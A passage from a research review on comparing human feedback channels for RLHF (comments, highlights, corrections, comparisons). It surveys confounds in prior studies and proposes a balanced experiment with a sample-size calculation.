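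Simulated people also make some channels look better than they are. Every correction in those simulations was an improvement, because the program discarded any that weren't. Noise was added in the same general way to every type of feedback, whereas a real person might be reliable when clicking and poor at demonstrating. *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a bachelor's thesis by Makarov (2024), simulated ratings mostly by using the true reward, which no human rater could match. The thesis leaves out written comments because they are hard to simulate, and the same difficulty may explain why simulated comparisons of channels rarely include language.

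Simulated highlights can also be misleading. Earlier studies generated them by marking every word that differed from a reference translation. Kreutzer and colleagues found this too harsh, citing a valid German translation of "Hazara population" that it marked as an error.

When a language model reads the comments, some of the improvement can come from its own knowledge. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking the model to improve summaries without any comment. Judges preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions that used a comment. The model therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain over 50% without feedback. It also fixed the annotator's main complaint 31% of the time without seeing the comment, compared with 50% when it saw it. A language model given the newspaper article and told only to "improve this" might well correct the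 date in summary A.

CH-Wang and colleagues didn't include this control in their experiment with highlights. A language model rewrote every disliked passage, and the resulting policy clearly beat one trained on comparisons. But some of that lead may come from the rewriting, which might have helped even if the highlights had been random.

In their test of critiques, Wang and colleagues tried to limit this effect by telling the editing model to make only the changes requested in the critique. But their prompt lets the model replace a fact described as wrong even if the critique doesn't include the right one. "The date is wrong" could then score as well as "The date should be 4 May", because the model can supply the correct date itself.

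The size of the language model matters for the same reason. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked models of several sizes to remove certain offensive words from sentences. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion did so only 8.2% of the time. Comments would have looked nearly worthless in an experiment with the smaller model. Today's models are better both at following comments and at improving text without them, so these results don't show how much a comment would add now.

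Preparation can favour one channel too. In the grid experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, comments beat comparisons only after the researchers wrote instructions for the commenters, and household objects on the grid gave people easy landmarks to name. Hirota and colleagues trained their software on hundreds of sentences about the same kitchen before the test. Wu and colleagues gave the people marking errors a definition of each error type. These steps are sensible, but they make it harder to tell whether the channel or the preparation produced the result.

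The learning method can matter as much as the feedback. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on a chatbot that could search the internet. Paid users said whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong, identified whether the search query, the use of the results or something else caused the problem, and supplied a better version of the faulty part. Feedback on the faulty part improved the chatbot more than feedback on the final reply, and comments and yes-or-no labels helped less.

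However, the team used the comments only to train the chatbot to predict what the user would write, which is an indirect way to learn from a complaint. The yes-or-no labels gave better results when a classifier guided the chatbot's choice of each word than when a reward model ranked finished replies. So a channel can do badly because researchers haven't found a good way to use it.

Length can also mislead. Scheurer and colleagues report that 77% of the comments concerned coverage, meaning the summary had left something out. When they tested ways to choose among revisions, judges preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Choosing by length ignores content, yet it did about as well as a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons, whose choices won 63% of the time.

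A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, the correlation between learned and true rewards was only weakly related to policy performance. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned rewards matched the true ones well, but the policies were disappointing. For a humanoid robot, policies came close to expert performance even though the rewards matched less well, especially with demonstrations. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes improved the policy while making the reward model less accurate. Researchers who compare channels only by reward-model accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one.

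### What is still missing

A limited search of the literature in October 2026 turned up no experiment in which real annotators gave comments, highlights, corrections and rankings on language-model outputs and researchers compared the resulting reward models. One may exist, but the closest studies that the search found cover only part of the question:

| Study | Channels | Real annotators | Similar time per channel | Reward model for each channel |
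|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020 | Highlights, corrections | Yes | In one test | No |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Highlights, comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Comments, comparisons | Yes | No | Only for comparisons |
| Metz and colleagues, 2025 | Six types, none in language | No | No | Yes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Highlights with reasons, comparisons | Yes | Nearly | No |

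The experiment by Wu and colleagues meets more of these conditions than any other in the table. But it used three reward models for highlights and one for comparisons, and its language models are now old. Makarov overlooked this experiment when he claimed in 2024 that no study had focused on comparing types of feedback for RLHF.

The most recent head-to-head test in the table, by CH-Wang and colleagues, dates from December 2025. Its strength is that the same annotators highlighted and compared the same answers. But four judges ranked seven models using only 263 comparisons of answers to 40 prompts. The policy had 8 billion parameters, and CH-Wang and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the method would improve the strongest models.

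Work from 2026 has mostly added critiques to comparisons instead of testing one against the other. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 also come with human critiques. Such a dataset can show whether adding critiques to the comparisons improves a reward model. A project manager also needs to know whether the time spent writing critiques would have been better spent on more comparisons.

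### An experiment that would fill the gap

A fair experiment could use news summaries like the one about the bridge and proceed as follows:

1. Prepare a long queue of articles in random order, with two summaries of each.
2. Give each channel the same number of annotator hours, including time for training and reading, and let its annotators get as far down the queue as they can.
3. Have every annotator use all four channels in turn, with a different article each time.
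4. Write instructions for every channel and revise them after pilots of equal length.
5. Train reward models of the same size from the same starting model, several times for each channel.
6. Test them on new pairs of summaries, sorted by the kind of fault.
7. Train a policy with each reward model and have new people judge the results.

Because the channels share a queue, faster ones cover more articles, as they would in practice. At the speeds in the 2023 summary study, 100 hours would yield about 5,850 comparisons or 1,970 comments. The experiment should also test reward models trained on the first 10 and 30 hours of data, because the best channel may depend on the number of annotation hours, as it did for translations.

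Four channels can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 annotators could each follow a different order. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the channels. Each annotator needs different articles for each channel, because someone who has just written a comment on a summary will probably compare it with another more carefully than usual.

The channels also need a common training method. The simplest is to convert all the feedback into pairs of summaries. Rankings and corrections already provide pairs, and a language model can create them from comments and highlights by revising the summary to follow the comment or repair the highlighted passage. As controls, the same model should revise the same summaries with no feedback, and again with comments and highlights from other summaries. Only the improvement beyond these controls is due to the annotators' feedback on that particular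 summary.

Converting a comment into a preference pair discards the reasons it gives, which a generative reward model could use. A second round should therefore use the best method for each channel, with the same amount of compute and the same number of tuning attempts for each. If comments do worse than the other channels in the first round but better in the second, the conversion caused their poor first result.

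The test pairs should cover faults that are easy or hard to name, and faults that are local or spread through the text:

| | In one place | Spread through the text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to name | The date is wrong | The main news comes last |
| Hard to name | One sentence sounds slightly off | The whole summary is oddly flat |

People who take no other part in the experiment can sort the faults. Several of them describe each fault and mark where it is. A fault counts as easy to name if another person can use the description to recognise it in a different summary, and as local if the marks overlap and cover little of the text. The evidence about reference suggests that comments should do best in the top row and highlights in the left column. Comparisons should have their best chance in the bottom right, where people can neither name the fault nor point to it.

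In each test pair, the better and worse summaries should have similar lengths, and the results should include the score of a rule that always picks the longer summary. People should judge the final policies with both comparisons and ratings, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

### How many test items it needs

Suppose that one reward model picks the better summary 70% of the time and another 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about this many independent test pairs:

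n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,374

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.05 is the difference between them. A slightly more precise formula gives 1,377, so about 1,380 pairs per channel is a sensible target.

Many existing tests are smaller. Scheurer and colleagues tested several reward models on 500 pairs each and reported accuracies from 71.2% to 74.2%, with standard errors of about 2 points. By the same formula, a test that used a separate set of 500 pairs for each model would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

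Testing both reward models on the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed, because the easy pairs that both get right no longer add noise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the pairs, about 630 pairs are enough to detect the same 5-point difference. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, using the same pairs doesn't reduce the number needed.

Other parts of the design increase the number of pairs needed. Four channels allow six comparisons, and each additional comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. A simple adjustment for this raises the number from about 1,380 to about 2,120 pairs per channel. Detecting a 5-point difference separately for each of the four kinds of fault takes 1,380 pairs of each kind, or 5,520 in total, before any such adjustment.

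Mistakes in the test labels increase the number of pairs needed even more. If 15% of the pairs have the wrong summary labelled as better, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.5, and the experiment needs about 3,000 pairs per channel. For factual errors, the experimenter can avoid mislabelling by adding the error to a good summary. For matters of taste, several people should vote on each pair.

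More test pairs can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose a reward model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs that differ only in their random starting point. With one run per channel, this variation alone gives the difference in accuracy between two channels a standard error of 2.8 points, however many test pairs there are. Five runs per channel reduce it to 1.3 points.
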